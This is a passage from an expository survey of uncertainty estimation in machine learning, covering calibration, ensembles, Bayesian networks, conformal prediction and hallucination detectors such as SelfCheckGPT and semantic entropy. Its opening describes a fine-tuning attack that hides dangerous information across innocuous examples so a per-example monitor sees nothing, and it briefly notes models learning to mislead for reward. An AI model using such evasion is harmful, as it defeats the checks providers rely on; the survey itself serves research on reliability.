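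An attacker can also avoid unfamiliar inputs on purpose. A paper listed by OATML describes an attack on services that let customers fine-tune a language model. Every example the customer submits is harmless, and none is unusual for the model. The dangerous information is in the pattern of small variations in wording across many examples, so a monitor that checks them one at a time detects nothing unusual.

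Experiments have directly tested whether a model's uncertainty reveals unfamiliar data, and the evidence varies with the method and the kind of shift in the data. Rudner and Toner also describe a difficulty of principle across four families of methods. Developers can train a model to report high uncertainty on chosen examples of unfamiliar data, but a hospital with a different scanner may produce images that are unfamiliar in another way. The members of an ensemble can all give the same wrong answer. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to produce a range that contains the true value in, say, 95% of cases, but the guarantee requires new data to come from the same source as the old. Rudner and Toner point out that the problems for which people most want uncertainty estimates are the ones that violate the method's assumptions. Exact Bayesian inference would faithfully represent a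 model's uncertainty, but nobody can carry it out for a modern network.

Deferring to a human prevents harm only if someone is available, has enough time, and will do better than the machine. McAllister and colleagues show how little time there can be. A typical laser scanner on a car has a range of about 100 metres, which the car covers in 3.3 seconds at 30 metres per second. Even if the alarm sounds the moment an obstacle comes into range, a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel will be 50 metres past the obstacle's position by then.

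The person may also be worse at the task than the machine. In Weller's example, the car hands over control on a foggy night in heavy traffic, when people have trouble seeing. McAllister and colleagues, including Weller, later wrote that driverless cars could see through fog and darkness better than people because they can use more of the electromagnetic spectrum. The best fallback for such a car might be to slow down without anyone's help. Their decision layer is designed to let uncertainty make the car more cautious without necessarily ending its control. This approach still requires a safe option. A car can often slow down, but a patient goes untreated if the hospital gives no diagnosis.

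The trailer crash is an awkward example for the same reason. The car had a driver, who seems not to have noticed the truck either. His presence alone did not prevent the crash, although an alarm might have made him look up.

Warnings can also change what people do when there is no warning. Suppose a doctor working with software that gives no confidence figures catches 40 of its 100 errors. A new version flags 60 of the 100, and the doctor catches two-thirds of those, but has come to trust unflagged results and catches none of the other 40. The total is still 40. Real doctors may do better or worse, so a developer has to test the person and the software together. Rudner and Toner accordingly count display design and operator training as part of the problem.

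### Safety progress or general capability?

Some safety researchers question whether better calibration should count as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that if safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, companies can pass off ordinary improvements as advances in safety. To check whether the benchmarks do this, Ren and colleagues combined many language models' results on standard tests into a single capability score for each model, then calculated how closely various safety benchmarks followed that score.

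Among calibration measures, the Brier score followed general capability closely, while calibration error alone did not. This is because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, but if that accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, its Brier score still improves from 0.24 to 0.09. Reporting this improvement as better calibration would mislabel a gain in accuracy.

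Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable. By that standard, calibration error is a legitimate target and the Brier score is a poor one. But calibration error is less useful than the Brier score for deciding which cases to refer to a person. A model that gives the same confidence for every scan can be perfectly calibrated without helping a doctor choose which scans to recheck. The Brier score also rewards a model for giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

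The disagreement is partly about what people mean by safety. If harm comes from error, as in Gal's cases, a more accurate cancer detector is safer, even though accuracy is also a capability. A property that correlates with capability across models may still help prevent accidents. But the correlation suggests that the property will improve anyway, so a researcher who wants to reduce risks that commercial development would leave alone has reason to work on something else. For someone worried about systems with the wrong goals, greater accuracy may even add to the danger.

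Uncertainty estimates had served both safety and capability from the start. Gal also used them in his thesis to learn from fewer labelled examples and to explore more efficiently, and Ghahramani had said that his main motive was to automate work that people did by hand. The description of his 2026 podcast episode includes the question of whether better machine uncertainty is one of the missing pieces in improving AI. A hospital that would never install a cancer detector without a confidence figure may install one that has it, so a feature that prevents some errors may also expose more patients to the rest.

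## Do the estimates hold up when conditions change?

Every neural network classifier outputs probabilities, so a new uncertainty estimate is worth having only if it improves on them. In 2017, Guo and colleagues measured how well calibrated those probabilities were on test data of the same kind as the training data. Most of the image and document classifiers they tested had an expected calibration error of roughly 4% to 10%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the calibration error was 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for an older five-layer network.

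Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, and so were networks trained with less weight decay. Guo and colleagues offered a plausible explanation, though they did not claim to have established the cause. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network's probabilities for new images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

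Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature T, before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, a score of 4 means 98% confidence, and T = 2 reduces this to 88%. Engineers choose the T that gives the best probabilities on labelled examples kept out of training. Choosing T takes a fraction of a second, and the scaling leaves the network's answers unchanged. For the 110-layer network, it cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method that fitted a matrix of numbers overfitted the held-out examples and raised the error to 25.5%.

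Later image classifiers needed less recalibration. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, including Neil Houlsby from the Cambridge work on active learning, tested newer models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the sliding filters used in most earlier image networks. Their calibration also worsened less under distribution shift. The overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found was therefore partly specific to one generation of networks.

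### Calibration on corrupted images

A fixed temperature does not adjust when the inputs change. Suppose a temperature of 2 turns a score of 4 into 88% confidence, and 88% of such answers are right on clean photographs. If blurred photographs produce the same scores but only 60% of the answers are right, the network's confidence is still 88%.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first large comparison of methods under such shifts. They trained networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Accuracy was bound to fall as the distortion grew, but a network with reliable uncertainty estimates would have become less confident to match, and its calibration would have held steady.

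No method's estimates held up fully. Temperature scaling worked well under mild distortion, but its calibration error rose sharply under strong distortion. Dropout and ensembles tended to do better there. Ensembles of ten networks had the best accuracy and calibration under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the gain. To check whether ensembles did better simply because they were bigger, Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters. These did no better than single networks of the original size under medium or strong distortion.

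The ranking was different on handwritten digits. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but performed best when the digits were rotated or moved sideways. But Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get the method to work on ImageNet. They also tested the digit classifiers on pictures of letters, where every answer would be wrong, and most methods still gave answers with high confidence. Ensembles were the best available choice in 2019, but their estimates still became less reliable as conditions changed.

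Researchers have since questioned what an ensemble's disagreement measures. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) found that the members of an ensemble disagree less as the networks get wider. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the measured disagreement fell from 0.228 to 0.110. Kirsch suggests this happens because a large network already behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones. If a small network's prediction has a variance of 0.04 between training runs, and a large network averages ten such independent predictions, the variance between large networks is only 0.004, even with no new data.

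Kirsch has not proved that this is the mechanism. The wider networks were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, so the estimates still ranked inputs usefully even as they shrank. But if an engineer sets an alarm threshold on one model and keeps it for a larger one, the alarm may stop going off.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) proves a related result for simplified models with more parameters than data. An ensemble of these models predicts almost exactly as one larger model would. The variance between its members measures how much predictions would change if the model had more capacity, which is not uncertainty in any usual sense. In experiments with real networks, larger single models have also matched the benefits of ensembles. This seems to conflict with the 2019 finding that doubling the number of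 filters did not help, although those networks were still smaller than an ensemble of ten.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested ensembles whose members were themselves Bayesian neural networks. These ensembles did better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data but worse on familiar data. To choose between them, a developer would have to know how often conditions will change.

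### Uncertainty in the wrong places

Benchmarks can show that an estimate fails without showing why. For two popular methods, researchers found the reason with pencil and paper.

Ian Osband of DeepMind argued in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016) that the spread of predictions under dropout need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer discussed this again in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The spread can also depend on things unrelated to uncertainty. If the earlier single-weight model is trained without weight decay to estimate a constant from noisy readings, its weight becomes the average reading. At the same dropout rate, its predictions then have a variance of 9 if the readings average 10, but zero if they average 0. With a flat prior, the variance of the exact posterior would not depend on the average.

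This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a system may use its uncertainty to decide what to try next. If that uncertainty doesn't reflect how much the system knows, it may keep testing options it already understands, or never test one it knows little about. Osband and colleagues proposed an ensemble in which each member includes a different random function that training cannot alter, so the members' predictions still differ where the data don't constrain them. Gal, Hron and Kendall answered the objection to dropout in *Concrete Dropout* (2017) by learning the dropout rate from the data. The rate can then fall as the training set grows, which lowers the estimated epistemic uncertainty.

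The other proof came from Cambridge and concerns gaps in the data. Suppose a model predicts patients' responses to a drug from trials on people in their twenties and seventies. Its uncertainty should be low for those ages and higher for a 50-year-old. Andrew Foong, David Burt, Yingzhen Li and Richard Turner showed in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) that some approximations cannot produce this pattern.

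For dropout, the proof is short. Take a network with one hidden layer, whose units pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. If dropout keeps each hidden unit with probability p, the variance of the output is

V(x) = p(1 − p) Σⱼ vⱼ² h(aⱼ(x))²

where aⱼ(x) is the input to unit j, h is the rule that replaces negative values with zero, and vⱼ is the unit's output weight. Each aⱼ is a straight-line function of x, so each squared term is zero up to some point and then curves upwards. A sum of such terms can never bulge upwards between two points. If the variance is 0.04 at both age groups, it is at most 0.04 at every age in between.

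Foong and colleagues proved a weaker limit for independent Gaussian weights. Along certain lines, such as one through the origin, the variance at a point closer to the origin than either cluster cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two clusters. In the example, the variance at such a point is at most 0.08, however wide the gap.

Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (the modern name for Neal's hybrid Monte Carlo) gave higher uncertainty in the gap, so the low uncertainty came from the approximations and not the Bayesian model. Foong and colleagues proved that both approximations can represent the right pattern in networks with more hidden layers, but in their experiments training often failed to find it. In an earlier workshop paper, Foong, Li, Turner and Hernández-Lobato had found that the linearised Laplace approximation handled gaps much better in small networks.

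### Sharpened posteriors

The natural response to these results was to look for more accurate approximations. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues questioned that goal in *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They sampled with great care from the posterior of an image classifier and of a network that judged whether film reviews were favourable. The Bayesian average over these samples predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. The predictions improved markedly when they replaced the posterior with a sharpened version:

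p_T(θ | D) ∝ p(θ | D)^(1/T)

Here T is again called a temperature, but it acts on the probabilities of whole networks and is unrelated to the T used to correct calibration. A posterior with T below 1 is called a cold posterior, and its advantage is called the cold-posterior effect. In the coin example, three heads in a row gave the biased coin a posterior probability of 0.85. With T = 1/2, that probability rises to 0.97, the value Bayes' rule would give after six heads.

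Under Bayes' rule, each observation counts exactly once, so counting it more than once, as cold posteriors in effect do, should not help. Many papers had nonetheless used cold posteriors as a practical trick, with little discussion. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that if the true posterior predicts badly, approximating it more closely is no improvement. They also knew of no publicised use of Bayesian neural networks in industry as of early 2020.

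Defenders of the Bayesian approach have offered several explanations for the cold-posterior effect, and they mostly attribute it to the model of the data. One explanation concerns data augmentation, which means training on flipped or shifted copies of each image. The usual code averages the log-likelihood over the copies, so ten copies together count as one observation, and the model treats the labels as noisier than they are. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues turned augmentation off in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), the effect almost disappeared.

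Laurence Aitchison pointed to how people build data sets. Suppose the curators keep an image only if three people independently give it the same label. If each person chooses label y with probability p(y | x), all three choose it with probability p(y | x)³. The correct likelihood is then the cube of the standard model's. Sharpening the likelihood accounts for the agreement between the labelers, which the standard model leaves out.

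Other researchers blame the prior. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) review this work in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* and call standard Gaussian priors on the weights unsatisfactory in most cases. Priors that make very large weights more likely seem to reduce the cold-posterior effect in some networks.

According to these explanations, which are convincing but limited, Bayes' rule is sound and researchers had been applying it to the wrong model. But they are little help to someone who needs trustworthy uncertainty estimates for a new problem, because that person still has to find out which assumption is wrong. This usually means tuning on held-out data, which may not resemble what the system will encounter later.

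### When exact inference does worse

In the same 2021 experiments, Izmailov and colleagues came closer to exact inference for a modern network than anyone had before, by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors and using the whole training set at every step. The sampling may still have missed parts of the posterior, since separate runs agreed much better in their predictions than in their weights. The Bayesian average beat both ordinary training and deep ensembles on ordinary test data, which supports the theory, but it did surprisingly badly on corrupted images.

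Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). In the standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which the computer stores as zero. The training data therefore contain no information about the weights attached to those pixels, so the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior. In ordinary training, weight decay pulls the same weights towards zero.

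Suppose a noisy camera gives 100 of these pixels a value of 0.5, and each weight has a prior variance of 1. Together, the pixels add a random amount with a variance of 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the input of a hidden unit. If that input would otherwise be −1, the unit should output zero, as it still does in the ordinary network. But because the unit passes on positive values and blocks negative ones, the random amounts do not cancel, and its average output over the posterior is about 1.5.

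The same problem arises beyond black corners, whenever some weighted sum of the inputs never varies in the training data. This is common in photographs because neighbouring pixels are so alike. Noise changes that sum, and the posterior has not been trained to ignore the change. Deep ensembles largely avoid this because weight decay also shrinks the unused weights of each member. An approximation less faithful to the posterior can therefore be more robust than a nearly exact one.

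This result complicates the safety argument. The Bayesian network becomes less certain far from its data, as it should, but the extra variation also makes its predictions worse. To fix this, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that gives little variance to the combinations of inputs that hardly vary in the training data. It made their networks more robust to many kinds of corruption. But the prior encodes the assumption that patterns absent from the training data should be ignored, which would be wrong if one of them mattered.

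Exact computation satisfies only one of the assumptions behind the Bayesian approach. In *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, the proceedings of a 2024 seminar published by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, Jeremias Knoblauch of University College London lists three: the model is correct, the prior captures real beliefs, and the computation is feasible. The coin that lands heads 70% of the time violated the first, and the dead pixels violated the second. Alexander Alemi adds in the same proceedings that Bayesian predictions are provably optimal only on average and only when the model is correct. The average is over all the worlds that are possible under the prior. Another method may do better in any one of those worlds, and the theorem doesn't cover worlds that the prior excludes.

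### The field's own assessment

Many of the people who built these methods now openly describe their weaknesses. Papamarkou and 24 co-authors, including José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, Yingzhen Li, Tim Rudner and Andrew Gordon Wilson, argued for Bayesian deep learning in a 2024 paper. They contend that epistemic uncertainty matters more than ever because modern networks have so many parameters that very different settings fit the same data. They expect the methods to be most useful where data are scarce, as in scientific experiments or when adapting a large model to a small data set.

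Papamarkou and colleagues nevertheless list many problems. Near-exact sampling often beats deep ensembles but takes far too much computation, and whether any practical Bayesian method can beat them is an open question. Gaussian processes are still the preferred choice for scientific discovery. The field has no agreed way to measure the quality of epistemic uncertainty. They even concede that if uncertainty estimates require extra computing power, it might be wiser to use that power to make the predictions more accurate.

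The seminar took place in November 2024 at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. Fortuin and colleagues report that the methods often "underdeliver in terms of real-world impact". They blame poor approximations, inflexible priors, a lack of suitable tests, and researchers who expected more from Bayesian methods than they can provide. This assessment comes from the centre of the Cambridge tradition, since Ghahramani and Mark van der Wilk were two of the seminar's four organisers.

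The participants debated the motion that Bayes' theorem is "broken for making predictions with large models". Supporters of the motion argued that Bayes' theorem is meant for beliefs about real things, but nobody has beliefs about the individual weights of a neural network. Opponents replied that the limitations come from how people apply the theorem, and that it is still useful for adapting a trained model to a small data set. They did not reach a consensus. Eric Nalisnick reported that treating only part of a network as uncertain had worked as well as treating the whole network as uncertain, and asked whether a fully Bayesian network could ever be worthwhile.

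Participants often asked for better benchmarks. They thought the field relied too much on image classification, and wanted tests that measure whether uncertainty estimates lead to better decisions. Band, Rudner and colleagues, including Gal, had built one such test in 2021. It uses retinal photographs from patients with diabetes, and measures how accuracy changes when a program refers the cases it is least sure about to a doctor. One task uses patients from a different country. This test is much closer to the use Gal described in his thesis than classifying blurred photographs from CIFAR-10 is.

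Seminar participants also asked what Bayesian methods offer that others do not. They acknowledged that other methods can sometimes produce uncertainty estimates too. They thought updating was a more distinctive benefit, because it lets a model learn from new data without complete retraining, and they singled out learning from a stream of data as a promising application.

Exact Bayesian updating has two testable properties. It reaches the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in batches. It is also coherent over time, which means that today's forecast equals the average of the possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by their probabilities. In the coin example, the forecast before any toss is a 70% chance of heads. One toss would change this to 75.7% after a head or 56.7% after a tail, and 0.7 × 75.7% + 0.3 × 56.7% is 70%.

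In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) tested four common approximations to Bayesian inference, including variational inference and the Laplace approximation, on synthetic data and real images. The methods did not update consistently, forgot old data when new data arrived, and violated coherence. Pituk and colleagues therefore advise caution about treating such networks as truly Bayesian, especially in active learning and in learning from a sequence of tasks, where the methods' supporters had hoped to show the clearest advantage.

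A follow-up workshop in Abu Dhabi in October 2025 had much the same aims as the Dagstuhl seminar. Its announcement, MBZUAI's *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, repeats that the methods often fall short of expectations. By May 2026, Papamarkou and a partly different group considered fully Bayesian language models out of reach for now. *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent* (2026) instead recommends Bayesian reasoning for the software that directs language models.

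### Conformal prediction

Fortuin and colleagues also complain that unrealistic hopes for Bayesian methods lead researchers to overlook simpler alternatives. One of these is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s. It needs no prior or posterior and works with any trained model. Its simplest form, for predicting a number with a target of 95%, has three steps.

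1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training, and record the size of the model's error on each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, and find the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For each new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 cases, the relevant error is the 95th smallest. If it is 3.2 units, every prediction gets a range extending 3.2 units either way. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, which would put the true value within the range. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, because its large errors make the ranges wider, and they contain the true value just as often.

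Statisticians call the required assumption exchangeability, which means that the cases would be equally probable in any order, so nothing distinguishes the new one from the old. A distribution shift violates this assumption. Suppose the errors follow a Gaussian distribution and the range covers 95% of them. If a new scanner doubles the typical error, the same range covers only 67%, and the method gives no warning.

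Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average. If 90% of patients are easy to diagnose and 10% are hard, a method that always covers the easy patients and covers half of the hard ones achieves exactly 95%. That figure doesn't show that the method fails half the time for the patients who most need it. Engineers can make the ranges more informative by dividing each error by the model's uncertainty estimate before sorting, which gives wider ranges to cases where the model is less certain. This requires a good uncertainty estimate, so conformal prediction can supplement Bayesian methods as well as compete with them.

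Papamarkou and colleagues see an advantage in Bayesian methods because they do not need exchangeability and can model how data depend on one another across space and time. But that model of dependence has to be right, and the experiments of 2020 and 2021 show how easily a standard model can be wrong. Conformal prediction can work with a bad model in familiar conditions, while a Bayesian model can extend to new conditions if someone has described in advance how they might differ.

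Two later methods relax the assumption. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed how to give more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new ones. With this weighting, the guarantee still holds when the mix of inputs changes, as long as the relation between inputs and answers stays the same and the user knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become. Someone who moves a model to a hospital with older patients may be able to estimate those changes. But if a new kind of image appears, there are no past cases to reweight.

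Gibbs and Candès took another route in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), by correcting the ranges as results come in. Let α be the desired rate of misses, here 0.05, and let αₜ be the rate that the method aims for on case t. After each case, the method sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the method adapts. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the target by 0.0095, which widens the next range, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen successes balance one miss, so coverage settles at 95% in the long run, however the data change. The guarantee resembles the theorem about calibrated weather forecasts without meteorology. It says nothing about how many misses follow a sudden change before the ranges catch up, and the method must learn each true answer soon after its prediction.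 A weather forecaster knows the next day whether it rained, but a hospital may need months to learn that a scan was misread.

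## Can language models tell when they are likely to be wrong?

A classifier gives each label in a fixed list a probability and picks one. A language model instead writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities. Answering a question therefore produces a huge number of probabilities, but none of them is the probability that the answer is true. Researchers call a fluent false statement from a language model a hallucination.

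### Why the older methods do not carry over

A fully Bayesian language model would average its next-token probabilities over a posterior for all its weights. In their May 2026 *Position* paper, Papamarkou and colleagues say this would take too much computation to be practical without major breakthroughs. They also concede that Bayesian ideas have not yet improved the best ways of training language models.

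Bayesian fine-tuning is a compromise that requires less computation. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a narrower task, and engineers often freeze the original weights and learn only a small correction to them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries. If the correction is the product of a 4,096-by-8 table and an 8-by-4,096 one, it has only 65,536 entries, which makes a Laplace approximation or a small ensemble feasible. The resulting posterior covers only the correction, however. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on 500 of its own records, the posterior can represent uncertainty about what those records imply but not about the frozen weights, so it may not flag a false claim about a drug that the model learned in its original training.

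Language models can learn from examples in their prompts, but this doesn't seem to make them behave reliably like Bayesians without being designed to. Experiments cited in *Position* found that pretrained models often violate conditions such as coherence over time when they learn this way, as the approximate Bayesian networks in Pituk and colleagues' tests did.

A separate problem is that a model's entropy over wordings can be high even when it is certain of the answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". If each version has a probability of one third, the entropy over wordings is 1.10 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), but the entropy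 over cities is zero because every version names Paris.

Longer answers also look less certain merely because they are longer. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a total probability of 12%. The usual correction averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, which brings the figure back to 90%. Farquhar and colleagues use this correction but admit that it has little theoretical justification.

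### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the whole answer is one token, such as A or B. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on such questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, when it learned to predict text, but less so after the later stage of reinforcement learning, when developers used human feedback to reward better answers.

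A simple case suggests why training on human feedback can make a model right more often but less well calibrated. Suppose that, among questions the model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right the rest of the time. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. But if each right answer earns one point, choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while always choosing A earns 0.7, so the reward pushes A's probability towards 100%. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human feedback reduces hallucinations such as common misconceptions.

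Temperature scaling, the one-number correction that Guo and colleagues applied to image classifiers, may recover some of the lost calibration. In *Estimating and Calibrating Uncertainty in LLMs*, a talk at the Newton Institute in Cambridge, Ivanova (2025) reported that applying it to the model's token probabilities markedly improved calibration at the level of meaning. It also improved results when the model answered only the questions on which it was most confident.

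A user can also ask the model how sure it is. But the model writes "90% sure" in the same way as it writes the answer, and nothing in that process ties the figure to how often the model is right. A variant called P(True) shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether a particular one is true, and reads off the probability of the token for "true". *Position* cites recent work in which language-model agents were systematically overconfident when asked for their chances of completing a task.

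Telling a model to answer only when sure is not reliable either. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, but because they differed, anyone who asked more than once would have had reason to doubt them.

### SelfCheckGPT

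In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used such disagreement to detect likely errors. They worked in the same Cambridge engineering department as the Machine Learning Group, but on speech and language. Their method needs neither a database of facts nor the model's internal probabilities, so it also works on a commercial chatbot that returns only text.

To check an answer, the method generates 20 more answers to the same prompt. For each sentence in the original, a second language model judges whether each of the 20 supports it. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average, so a sentence that 14 of the 20 answers fail to support scores 0.7. Another version replaces the second language model with a smaller program trained to recognise contradictions, and the simplest version looks for words that rarely appear in the other answers.

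Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopaedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled the passages' 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were accurate. The table shows how well several methods ranked the sentences, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which reaches 100 if every false sentence ranks above every true one. The last column covers the harder task of finding sentences with major errors in passages that GPT-3 had not entirely made up.

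| Method | Any false sentence | Major errors in partly true passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| GPT-3's least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction program | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, second language model | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Second language model with Wikipedia text | 93.6 | 65.3 |

Agreement among answers did better than token probabilities on both tasks. In the last row, the second language model compared each sentence with the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 answers. This helped a great deal on the harder task but hardly at all on the easier one, where so many sentences were false. Agreement is therefore only a partial substitute for checking the facts.

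The best version takes a lot of computation. The passages had about eight sentences each, so checking each one against 20 answers takes roughly 160 queries per passage, on top of generating the answers. Four answers worked nearly as well as 20 for ranking whole passages (a correlation with human judgements of 0.76, compared with 0.78).

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy also compares repeated answers, but it groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across those groups. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal developed it in Gal's group at Oxford.

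1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in their main experiments), changing only the random draws.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model makes this judgement with the question in view, because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to the right question.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy:

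SE = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

If the token probabilities are unavailable, the fraction of answers in each group can replace P(group), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this worked about as well.

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

The entropy of ten answers is highest, at 2.30 nats, when no two have the same meaning. It is 0 when all ten have the same meaning. A system that passes questions to a person when the entropy exceeds 0.5 nats would do so in the first case, but in the second it would return the shared answer, even if that answer were wrong.

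Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim only to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that another random draw might have changed them. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a different one. The researchers write that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". This can happen when a model has learned a common misconception, reasons wrongly in the same way each time, or has learned to mislead because that earned a reward.

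They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, biology, general knowledge, real Google searches and school mathematics. Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, which means that it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time. The AUROC was 0.691 for ordinary entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). A classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity reached 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different set. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, so it avoids that particular failure.

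The tests counted every wrong answer, including the consistent errors that the method cannot detect. A score of 0.790 therefore suggests that many of these models' errors were arbitrary. The same may not be true of newer models. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive for very capable models.

For longer texts, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they averaged the entropy of the answers over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

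Grouping answers by meaning can raise false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method counted two meanings. Ambiguous questions can also cause false alarms. A model may answer "When did the war end?" with several dates, even if it has learned all of them correctly. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate uncertainty due to ambiguity from uncertainty due to ignorance. Their ten answers come from one setting of the model's weights, so their method, unlike BALD, cannot measure disagreement between hypotheses.

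Semantic entropy also describes a question rather than a particular answer, so it can miss rare slips on easy questions. Such slips still happen. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. If a model gives the right answer 95% of the time and the same wrong one otherwise, the entropy is only 0.20 nats, and a threshold of 0.5 would not flag the wrong answers. SelfCheckGPT suits this case better because it compares a particular answer with the model's other answers, most of which would contradict a wrong one.

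Later researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed to estimate semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates it directly from a model's internal activity, without repeated answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) still uses repeated answers but needs much less computation because it uses Bayesian estimation.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain why models state guesses as facts, beginning with pretraining, where good calibration can itself lead to false statements. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1/365, which correctly reflects its lack of information. But when the model outputs one of those dates, the reader sees a definite statement that is almost certainly false.

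They prove that for facts with no pattern to learn, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The proof builds on an idea from Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a survey are the only ones of their species seen, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the fraction of facts that appear only once indicates how many facts are missing from the training data.

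After pretraining, developers can teach a model to avoid these errors by writing "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for it. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that writes "I don't know" when it is unsure.

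Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

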